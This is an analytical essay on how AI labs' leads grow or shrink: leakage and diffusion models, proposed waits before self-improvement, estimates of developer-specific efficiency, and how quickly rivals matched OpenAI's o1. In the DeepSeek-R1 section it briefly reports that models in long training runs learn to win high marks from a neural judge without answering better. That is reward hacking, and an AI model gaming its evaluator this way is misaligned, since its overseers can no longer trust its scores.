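He compared projects that keep all their ideas private to two identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart, just as the leading lab's time lead over the other stays constant. He then supposed that the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes 90% from public research. In the analogy, most of the acceleration now comes from a strong wind blowing on both cars. The front car's lead in distance grows slightly, while its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

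The two cases differ because the follower speeds up at different times. A follower that relies on its own private research speeds up only when it reaches the level at which the leader sped up. A follower that relies on public research speeds up on the same day as the leader, but from further back, so it covers the same distance in less time than the leader did.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. But his conclusion depends on public research speeding up, and automating research at one lab may not speed it up. In the example with 100 ideas a year, suppose that two labs each find 10 ideas in-house and take 90 from outside, and that the leader is three months, or 25 ideas, ahead.

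If all research becomes ten times as productive, both labs gain 1,000 ideas a year. The leader is still 25 ideas ahead, but the follower now gains that many in nine days. Kokotajlo had this case in mind, and his correction is right about it.

If the leader's in-house research alone becomes ten times as productive, and the leader publishes none of it, the leader gains 190 ideas a year while the follower still gains 100. After a year the gap is 115 ideas, which would take the follower almost 14 months to close. The time lead has grown more than fourfold, the opposite of what the correction predicts.

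The solo speed-up may not last a year. If the follower automates three months after the leader, the gap by then is 47.5 ideas. At its new pace of 190 a year, the follower needs three months to produce that many, so it is still three months behind, as it was at the start. A short head start in automation therefore widens the gap in ideas but not the lead in time. The time lead grows if the follower automates later than its original lag implies, perhaps because it lacks the chips or because the leader keeps its best model for internal use.

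One reader replied to the correction that leaks, theft and spying might not speed up as much as technology does, which would make ideas easier to hoard than in the past. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but was unsure whether it could outweigh the automatic loss of time. The leaking case supports the reader on capability, because faster research always allows a larger gap when ideas leak after a fixed delay.

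Another reader asked whether the ability to take over should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo said it might and called his model "a bit janky". If the reader is right, the correction matters much less, because the lead in ideas grows even in the example with the wind. A third reader asked what would change if ideas got harder to find. Kokotajlo had not modelled this but did not expect it to overturn the result. For private labs, the result holds because β affects the capability lead but not the time lead.

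The correction also moved Kokotajlo closer to the view of Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose picture of fast but widely distributed growth had prompted the original argument. Christiano had accepted that a major country might pull decisively ahead, but not that a company would. Kokotajlo still thought a company could probably do it if it was doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Under the formula for mixed ideas, a tenfold increase in such a company's own output would make it 3.7 times as fast.

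### A follower that learns more the further it is behind

A fixed leakage delay treats every idea alike. Ideas might instead spread faster when the gap is wide, because a follower far behind has more to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a model on this assumption. The leader and follower are countries, but the equation would suit two labs as well. If F is the leader's capability and F_B the follower's, then

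dF_B/dt = own research + δ(F − F_B)

The second term is diffusion, the part of the follower's progress that comes from the leader's ideas. Each month it closes a fraction δ (delta) of the remaining gap, so it falls to zero if the follower catches up.

To find out how much time a lead is worth, Gan asks what happens if the leader halts. Write G for the gap at that moment and a for the speed of the follower's own research, which Gan first holds constant. (This a is a speed, not the constant in the law of motion.) The follower starts out at speed a + δG. Its own research closes the same distance each month, but diffusion closes a fixed share of an ever smaller gap, so the follower slows down as it approaches. It catches up after

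T* = ln(1 + u)/δ months, where u = δG/a

The ratio u is what the follower gets from the leader divided by what it finds through its own research. If u is close to zero, a follower that was keeping pace six months behind needs six months to catch up. If u is about four, it needs twelve months.

In Gan's full model, where research also speeds up as capability and computing power grow, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap a month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Gan derived these figures by taking a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and solving for the amount of diffusion that would reconcile them, so the 81% is only as reliable as those judgements. With constant speeds and the same catch-up time, diffusion's share would be 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag.

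The next table shows how long different kinds of followers, all starting six months behind, would need to catch up with a halted leader. Gan gives the follower more research of its own in the rows with less diffusion, except in the last row, where the only change is slower diffusion.

| Follower, six months behind | Months to catch up with a halted leader |
|---|---|
| 81% of initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 |
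| 61% from diffusion | 9.1 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 |
| No diffusion, keeps pace through its own research | 6.0 |
| No diffusion, as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 |
| Original follower, with diffusion half as fast | 14.9 |

If the leader stops, a follower that does more of its own research is a greater threat than one that does less, even if both are six months behind at that point. The follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in less than six months, because computing power has grown since the leader was at the follower's level. Two American labs are probably more alike in chips and research ability than Gan's two countries, so the shorter catch-up times may fit them better.

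In Gan's equation, the gap settles at (v − a)/δ if the leader moves at a steady speed v. Dividing by v gives a time lead of (1 − a/v)/δ, which can never exceed 1/δ, however fast the leader moves. Diffusion of this kind therefore works much like a leakage delay of 1/δ months.

With constant speeds, a six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time, δ is about 13% a month and the limit on the time lead is 7.5 months. If the leader then became eight times as fast while the follower's own research did not change, the time lead would rise only from 6 to 7.3 months. The gap in capability would grow almost tenfold, even though the follower learns a great deal from the leader.

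The result depends on δ staying the same while the leader speeds up. δ would fall if the leader published less, or if its automated researchers made discoveries faster than people elsewhere could understand them.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes speed limits on self-improvement among five principles for a law on frontier AI. He recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to make future ones more capable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This would interrupt the feedback from one model to the next. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days.

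A complete halt of 90 days would be shorter than every catch-up time in the table above for a leader six months ahead, but it might not be for a leader with closer rivals. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". With the growth in computing power that Gan assumes, a rival three months behind would catch up in about 78 days if it had as many chips as the leader and learned nothing from it. A rival like Gan's original follower, which relies mostly on diffusion, would need about six months.

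A wait sets the lab back less than a halt would, because the lab continues its research with the older model. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days sets the lab back by w(1 − 1/k) days.

| Speed of research with the new model, relative to the old | Days lost in a 14-day wait | Days lost in a 60-day wait | Days lost in a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
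| 1.25 times | 3 | 12 | 18 |
| 2 times | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 8 times | 12 | 53 | 79 |

If a new model brings a modest improvement, the longest wait sets a lab back by less than three weeks. If it brought the whole eightfold speed-up at once, the wait would set the lab back almost as much as a halt. The wait therefore sets a lab back most when automated research is about to give it the largest lead. The setback recurs with each model the rule covers.

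If the rule applies to all labs, it doesn't necessarily change who is ahead. When ideas are fully private, the follower catches up a little while the leader waits, then loses the same amount during its own wait. If the rule applies only to the leader, the leader's loss is permanent. Leaks make this worse for the leader, because with a one-month leakage delay, a rival outside the rule could start using the methods behind a new model while the leader was still waiting to use the model.

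An American law would not bind developers in China. Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter summary of the essay. In one of Gan's simulations, the leading country's labs must always do research with the model from a fixed number of months earlier, which is close to what Amodei proposes, while the follower continues at full speed. The rule lowers the risk of a catastrophe caused by the leader but raises the risk for the world as a whole. It slows the leader most near the end, when capabilities are high, so the follower can catch up. The scenario is illustrative and assumes a very high risk, so the result is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect.

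### If every lab published at once

So far, each lab's research effort has been taken as given, but in reality it depends partly on whether research can put the lab ahead. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a companion to the paper on agreements, models three labs that each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe would destroy all three labs' stakes.

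In Gan's model, the race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the labs keep their findings private, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research and the race takes 18 months. When every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings, the labs cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power and the same progress takes 69 months. The probability of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

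No lab can get ahead any more, so research no longer improves a lab's chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research also advances the frontier for all of them, so each lab considers all of the danger it adds instead of a third of it. Losing the prize incentive has the larger effect in the order in which Gan removes the two incentives. If labs kept separate frontiers but the prize no longer rewarded speed, that change alone would lead them to cut research to 0.33%, and the race would take 55 months.

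This differs from the result for the ten labs that shared everything and all sped up, because those labs kept up their research even when it could no longer gain them a lead, whereas labs in Gan's model cut back. Gan also averages the labs' research instead of adding it together, so pooling ideas brings no extra speed. Adding it together would not change the final pace, because each lab would cut its own research further.

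The results depend heavily on the assumed danger. The 75% is a scenario assumption from the AI Futures Project, and the labs in the model know the risk and respond to it. They also believe that time spent on safety research reduces it. If safety research taught them nothing, a slower race would only expose them to the risk for more months, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The model also leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the race, which would give them another reason to improve their products.

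Gan names three ways real publication falls short of this ideal. A lab that publishes after a delay keeps a head start for that long, which brings back part of the race. Labs can also keep some research private. And foreign rivals can read whatever a lab publishes, which the model ignores. Delay matters most once research is automated, because a one-month delay would again give a lab a capability lead of about 6x.

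### Unequal chips, and leads that buy more of them

A difference in computing power can undo any of these results. Suppose that two labs keep all their ideas private, with none published or stolen, that r is 1, and that a lab's research output rises with the square root of its chips, as in Gan's models. If the leader has twice as many chips as the follower, it progresses 1.4 times as fast. At the recent pace of software progress, a three-month lead then grows to eight months within a year. If the follower has twice as many chips as the leader, it closes the same three-month gap in about seven months.

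Growth in everyone's computing power favours the follower, because it reaches each software level later than the leader did and so has more chips at that point than the leader had. If research capacity doubles every year, as Gan assumes, a six-month lead between two otherwise identical private labs shrinks to 3.3 months after one year and 1.7 after two. The finding that the time lead stays constant therefore holds only for a fixed stock of chips, or over a period so short that the stock barely changes.

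A lead can also help a lab buy chips, because better software brings in revenue and investors. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* lists a known leader's ability to attract talent and money among the factors that lengthen a lead. Keeping innovations off the market has the opposite effect, because the lab loses sales and competitors that do sell may outgrow it. A lab can avoid some of this loss by selling access to a model while keeping the methods behind it secret.

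If each lab's chips depend only on its own software level, the follower can buy as many chips at a given level as the leader had there. The time lead then stays constant, but the capability lead may explode even when r is below 1. With r at 0.86 and the other assumptions unchanged, progress stops slowing down if every doubling of software brings a lab 7% more chips. But if software doubles every 11 days, the lab would need about nine times as many chips after a year, probably far more than it could buy and install in that time.

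The time lead grows if chips instead go to whichever lab is ahead. The follower can't use the chips that the leader buys, so it reaches each level with fewer chips than the leader had at that level. It would fall further behind even if it took only a month to learn whatever the leader knew.

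## Statistical estimates of developer-specific efficiency

How far one lab can pull ahead depends on how much it knows that its rivals don't, which has so far been an assumption. One way to measure it is to compare models that different labs trained with the same amount of computing power. If one lab's models consistently score higher, that lab probably has better methods or data. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) makes this comparison for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It finds very large differences in efficiency between developers, but also that computing power accounts for 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier.

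### From a test score to a compute multiple

Most of the scores come from a public leaderboard on which the company Hugging Face tested openly downloadable models. The test is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and Mertens and colleagues adjusted the scores for lucky guesses. They calculated each model's training compute with a standard formula, which multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and then by six. Their regression is

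ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + b log₁₀(C) + P + D + e

Here y is the model's score and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. P is the same for every model released in the same period, so it captures progress that all developers share. There are three periods of nine to twelve months. D is the developer effect, which is the same for all of one developer's models. The residual is e. Ten major developers have their own D. The others fall into three groups by the average compute of their models, and the group with the lowest average is the baseline.

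Dividing a developer's effect by b, the increase in log-odds from ten times the compute, expresses the effect as a number of tenfold increases in compute. Microsoft's effect is 1.407 and b is 0.789, so its advantage is worth about 1.78 tenfold increases, or 10^1.78 ≈ 60 times the compute. If a small developer's model scores 20%, the regression predicts about 51% for a Microsoft model with the same compute. The small developer would need about 60 times the compute to match it.

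The effect for the last period is 0.692, which converts to 7.5x by the same method. Reaching a given score therefore took 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024. The table gives the converted figures for all ten major developers.

| Developer | Developer effect | Standard error | Compute multiple, relative to small developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3x |
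| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8x |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2x |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0x |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7x |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10x |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13x |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23x |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5x |
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61x |

Microsoft and Nvidia rank far ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is odd for a ranking of secret knowledge because those three closed labs generally had the strongest models of the period. The estimates for the three are also very imprecise. With b held at 0.789, the 95% range for OpenAI runs from 0.2x to about 550x.

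Much of that imprecision probably affects OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alike. Their models use far more compute than the small developers' models, so a slight error in b shifts all three effects in the same direction. Comparisons among the three should be more reliable, and their estimated multiples differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

Every multiple in the table also depends on b. With Microsoft's effect held fixed, its multiple would be 27x if b were one standard error higher and about 230x if b were one standard error lower. Labs' decisions could also bias b. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that labs choose how much compute to use after learning how good their algorithms are. If a lab scales up when it has found a better recipe, some of the recipe's benefit will look like a benefit of compute.

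Whitfill criticised an earlier study for assuming that all labs were equally efficient at any one time, and calculated that this assumption might have led the study to overstate progress about ninefold. Developer effects remove the bias from constant differences between labs, but not the bias that arises when a lab's recipe improves during the sample and the lab changes its compute in response.

### Why the developer share ranges from 14% to 34%

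Mertens and colleagues also used the Shapley method to estimate how much of the variation in scores each factor explains. The method adds the factors to the regression in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the fit. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, developer effects 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models.

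The developer share reaches 34% only in part of the data. For the 122 models from major developers, the regression explains 64% of the variation and compute alone explains 45%, which leaves at most 19% for developers and shared progress together. The higher developer shares appear when the models are split at the median compute into two groups of 61. Compute varies less within each group, so it explains a smaller share of the variation and developers explain a larger one, even if the labs' know-how is unchanged.

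Suppose that developers' efficiency has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, and that only efficiency and compute matter. If compute has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, differences between developers explain 6% of the variance. If compute's standard deviation is also half an order of magnitude, they explain 50%.

The full sample also understates how much developers matter. The 687 models from smaller developers share just three group effects, so any difference between two developers in the same group counts as a difference between individual models. For both reasons, the percentages don't measure what fraction of a frontier lab's software is private. The compute multiples are closer to the quantity needed to model rival labs.

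Models from the same developer also differ widely in efficiency. After removing the developer and period effects, Mertens and colleagues found that a major developer's model at the 10th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times as much compute to reach a given score as one at the 90th. On a test of difficult mathematics, the ratio is 186. Some of this variation must come from specialisation, since a model tuned for programming may do worse on an academic exam. A lab's average therefore depends heavily on which models it releases.

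### Computing power at the frontier

The frontier result compares the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B (30.2%), with the best model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (84.6%), an improvement of 2.5 in log-odds. Mertens and colleagues attribute +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to shared progress, +0.3 to the difference between the two developers and −1.3 to the particular models. Compute alone would have produced more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 appears very inefficient for an OpenAI model.

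OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues use a figure of about 4 × 10^27 operations, based on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.4 × 10^25, about one sixtieth as much. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, a typical rate, that would be between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 operations. Even 100,000 chips running at full 16-bit speed for 165 days would reach only about 1.4 × 10^27.

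With these lower figures and the same b, compute contributes 1.5 to 2.3 of the 2.5 log-odds gain. It is still the largest contributor but no longer explains the whole gain, and at least half of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears. Rerunning the regression with corrected figures would also change b and the developer effects.

Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without any estimates from LifeArchitect.ai and again found that compute was the main driver. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest in that sample, at 73.2%. Its gain over Llama 2 70B is about 1.8 in log-odds, of which they attribute 1.5 to compute. However, DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek reports that 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active per token and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

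The study's compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8, matches a calculation that uses all 671 billion parameters. Using only the active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10^24, one eighteenth as much. Compute would then explain only about 0.5 of the 1.8 log-odds, if b stayed the same. DeepSeek's overall multiple of 2.3x is probably too low for the same reason. This is a serious error in the check meant to show that the frontier result doesn't depend on guesses.

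The guesses also cause a subtler problem. Alan D. Thompson (2026), who runs LifeArchitect.ai, estimates the size of closed models partly from their scores on tests, including MMLU-Pro. Thompson also uses evidence such as prices, chip supplies and private conversations with labs. Some of the estimates have held up well. For example, Thompson put xAI's Grok-3 at 3 trillion parameters, and xAI's chief executive later gave the same number.

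If a lab has a secret method that makes its training ten times as efficient, someone estimating its compute from its high score alone may conclude that it used ten times as much compute. In the regression, the lab's score then looks normal for the inflated compute figure. Compute estimates based on scores therefore tend to hide private advantages at the labs where they matter most. Epoch AI also infers the compute of some closed models from test scores, so its lower figures don't fully avoid this problem, although the estimate based on GPT-4.5's chips does.

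### Which advantages are secret

Mertens and colleagues define developer-specific technology broadly, as anything that lets a company consistently get better results from the same compute. It can include better datasets, engineering skill and access to a strong "teacher" model whose outputs help train a smaller one. Some of these are lab-specific knowledge, but others are public methods or compute that the formula leaves out.

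Nvidia's Minitron 4B is the clearest case. It is behind the finding that the compute a major developer needs for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 operations for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Minitron. Nvidia started with a 15.6-billion-parameter model already trained on 8 trillion tokens, removed the least important parts and retrained the rest on only 94 billion tokens (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024, *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*).

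The figure of 10^21.4 matches the retraining alone. Training the original model took about 300 times as much compute, and including it would put Minitron at about six times the compute of Flan-UL2 instead of one fiftieth. A company that already has the large model and also wants a small one still saves compute this way. But the method isn't secret, because Nvidia published it along with the finished models.

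A similar question applies to Microsoft's multiple. Its Phi models are small and learn largely from synthetic text, and Epoch AI mentions them as a good example of how such data can save compute. Much of that text came from OpenAI's models, so some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency may be knowledge that OpenAI developed and that reached Microsoft through a form of distillation.

Microsoft's advantage also seems to be specific to small models. Mertens and colleagues ran separate regressions for major developers' smaller and larger models, and estimated that Microsoft was about 20 times as efficient as DeepSeek among the smaller models but only 1.3 times as efficient among the larger ones. Correcting the count of DeepSeek-V3's compute might well put DeepSeek ahead among the larger models.

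The choice of baseline, by contrast, makes the major developers' advantages look smaller. Many models on the leaderboard are modified versions of other developers' models, and Mertens and colleagues traced 770 entries to 211 base models. If a hobbyist adapts a Qwen model, the result benefits from Alibaba's data and training methods, but it counts as a small developer's work with the original model's compute. Qwen's multiple of 7.0x therefore leaves out most of the benefit that Alibaba passed on by releasing the model. A comparison with developers who trained their models from scratch would probably give larger multiples.

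### Public methods that favour large labs

Labs can also differ in efficiency when they know the same things. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with the size of the training run. By combining the gains from the main innovations up to 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency over the LSTM at the scale of that year's models. The switch to the transformer contributed 352x, and a better balance between model size and training data another 3.7x. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

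Both methods were public. DeepMind, Google's sister company, published the rule for balancing size and data in 2022. But a lab with large computing clusters still gained much more from these methods than a small lab did. The size of the effect is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most about 10^18 operations and extrapolated to 10^23.

The regression by Mertens and colleagues assumes that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. They tested this by letting b change between periods and found no statistically significant change. But the estimates rise from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, and the standard errors are too large to rule out an important effect. Taken at face value, the increase means that progress between those periods was worth about four times as much to a model with a thousand times the compute. The main regression,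 with one b for all periods, would then attribute this benefit to compute, to the developer or to the individual model, although none of it came from private knowledge.

### Later evidence from the same leaderboard

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a follow-up. It covers about 5,000 models from the leaderboard and 2,400 others released up to March 2026. It estimates the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute and checks whether newer models score above that boundary, but it does not estimate developer effects.

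On MMLU-Pro, boundaries estimated from one period held for the next to within two percentage points, whereas the boundary for difficult mathematics kept rising. This agrees with the earlier regression, in which nearly all shared progress came early. It was worth 7.8x by the second period, which ended in June 2024, and 7.5x in the third. Among major developers alone, it was worth about 2.2x by the end, and the estimate was not statistically different from zero.

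Other evidence points to faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) matched individual models with later ones that reached the same capability with less compute. It found a median reduction in compute of about tenfold a year, though it calls the method quite unreliable. That analysis combines many tests, while MMLU-Pro mainly measures academic knowledge, which seems to depend heavily on model size. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best recent models with 13 billion parameters can reach about 94% on the mathematics test but only 52% on MMLU-Pro. A lab with a secret, better way to teach models mathematics or programming could have a large advantage that hardly appears in its MMLU-Pro scores.

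### Secrets that leak within a period

A developer effect is an average over the whole sample, so it measures permanent advantages better than temporary ones. Suppose a lab discovers a method that makes training ten times as efficient and keeps it secret for the first three months of a nine-month period, and then everyone uses it. If the lab releases models at a steady rate, its average advantage over the nine months is 10^(1/3), or about 2.2x. In later periods the lab has no advantage, and the tenfold gain counts entirely as shared progress.

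The 7.5x estimate for shared progress may therefore include many discoveries that began as one lab's secret. It also includes copying and distillation, because the regression has no data on how methods spread. Advantages that lasted for only part of the sample fall mostly within the 47% of variation specific to individual models. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they had too few models to let each company's effect change over time.

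Even a permanent time lead would be hard to detect. Shared progress of 7.5x between the midpoints of the first and last periods works out to about 3.5x a year. The table shows how much more efficient a lab would be if it stayed a fixed number of months ahead, both at that pace and at Epoch AI's best guess of 10x a year.

| Constant time lead | Advantage if efficiency rises 3.5x a year | Advantage if it rises 10x a year |
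|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4x | 1.8x |
| 6 months | 1.9x | 3.2x |
| 12 months | 3.5x | 10x |

The standard error of OpenAI's developer effect alone corresponds to a factor of 7.5, so the study could easily miss a lead of six months, or even a year, over small developers. Comparisons between frontier labs would be more precise if their compute figures were reliable, but an error of 18x or 60x in a single model's figure is far larger than the effect of a three-month lead. The similar multiples for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are therefore consistent both with labs that share nearly everything and with labs that keep important secrets for a few months at a time.

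Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, are probably an example of such a secret. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024, and rivals had their own within months. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that with the new techniques, the main training run needed roughly a tenth of the compute to reach the same performance. It concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at programming and search.

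Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute such models use while answering. When they included these models, scale accounted for less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. Their sample also ends in March 2025, before most of the growth in reinforcement learning and before AI systems did much of the labs' research. If automated research speeds up discovery, a secret that raises efficiency tenfold could be found and leak well within one of the study's nine-month periods.

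## How quickly rivals have matched new methods and models

Secrets that last only a few months don't show up in averages over nine-month periods. Counting the days until rivals had a particular new method is a more direct way to estimate the leakage delay. Reasoning models are the best-documented case, because the release dates are known and one of OpenAI's rivals published its method.

### From o1 to R1

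On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement, disclosed the main idea, which was to train the chain of thought with large-scale reinforcement learning. This method rewards a model for successful attempts. Graphs in the announcement showed that scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose steadily as the model received more of this training and spent more time on each problem.

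OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, how it scored the model's attempts, or which problems it used. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users and showed them summaries, giving "competitive advantage" as one reason.

The table lists some of the main releases that followed. Most of the dates come from Epoch AI's database of models.

| Date | Release or announcement | Days after o1-preview |
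|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1-Lite-Preview | 69 |
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI gives developers the full o1 | 96 |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3, o1's successor | 99 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, with its weights and a paper | 130 |
| 19 February 2025 | xAI announces Grok-3 mini | 160 |
| 24 February 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 |
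| Late March 2025 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 200 |

DeepSeek (2024) advertised "o1-preview-level performance" for its November model on AIME and a second mathematics test. A forum post from the same day, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, described the model as weaker on other kinds of tasks. OpenAI also already had a better model, the full o1, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's September announcement reported AIME scores of 44.6% for o1-preview and 74.4% for the full o1.

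DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition in January, beating the mathematics result OpenAI had published 130 days earlier, in September. On graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, still below o1's 77.3%. No company other than OpenAI took the lead on Epoch AI's index until Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's o3 overtook it about two weeks later, according to Epoch AI's data.

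DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), disclosed much of what OpenAI had withheld. Training starts from DeepSeek-V3, a language model without special reasoning training. The model writes 16 answers to each problem. A program rewards answers that match the known solution or, for code, pass a set of tests. It also rewards answers in the right format. An algorithm called GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely.

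If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, each correct answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 answers are right, or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Training with this method alone raised accuracy on AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek also explains in the paper that it avoided using a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because during long training runs a model finds ways to earn high marks from such a judge without giving better answers. The peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), adds settings such as the learning rate and the number of training steps (10,400).

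DeepSeek released samples of its data but not the full set. Even so, the AI researcher Huan Sun thought R1 might have inspired almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 up to September, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

The reasoning training cost DeepSeek $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the underlying model. The $294,000 is roughly what this final step costs a lab that already has a good language model and knows the method, and it excludes the cost of working out the method.

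### AlphaFold 2

Rivals took longer to catch up in an older case from biology. In late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, by a wide margin. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which came close to it, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The team knew the outline of DeepMind's design, including its use of attention, but not the exact architecture or the details of training. DeepMind published those on 15 July 2021, the same day RoseTTAFold's paper came out.

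On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. The outline was enough for the team to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy. Training RoseTTAFold took only four weeks, so the team probably spent most of the seven months working out the method.

Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold's training run took 1.4 × 10^21 operations, about half of AlphaFold 2's 3 × 10^21. That estimate seems to leave out the chips' tensor cores, which are special circuits for the matrix calculations in neural networks. If the team used them, the same calculation gives about 5.8 × 10^21. RoseTTAFold would then have used more computing power than AlphaFold 2 for a worse result, and DeepMind's remaining advantage in know-how would look larger.

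### How far behind released models are

Labs rarely announce when they learned a rival's method, so researchers measure the lag between released models instead. They usually compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models now come from Chinese labs.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how far open models trail closed ones using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. When an open model's weights become public, he counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no open model had beaten Kimi's score.

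Moonshot had been selling access to the same model since 23 October, as Willison reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Counted from that date, the lag was only 52 days.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For every day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of estimates from resampled data. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

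The same data support an even longer lag. Open models were on average 8 points below the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that pace it rises 8 points in about seven months.

Part of the difference arises because labs release models in steps. As *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains, a follower's model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier leader's. Raschka counts the lag from the first closed model at or above the follower's score, which tends to understate it because the leading lab probably passed that score earlier.

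The choice of test matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a much longer lag on those with private questions. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and open-weight developers may do more of this. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports hacking tests run by Britain's AI Security Institute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further results on hacking and on reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

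| Models compared with the closed or American frontier | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | Raschka | 3 months |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | Raschka | 6 months |
| Open-weight models, 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | 3 months on average |
| Open-weight models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter test |
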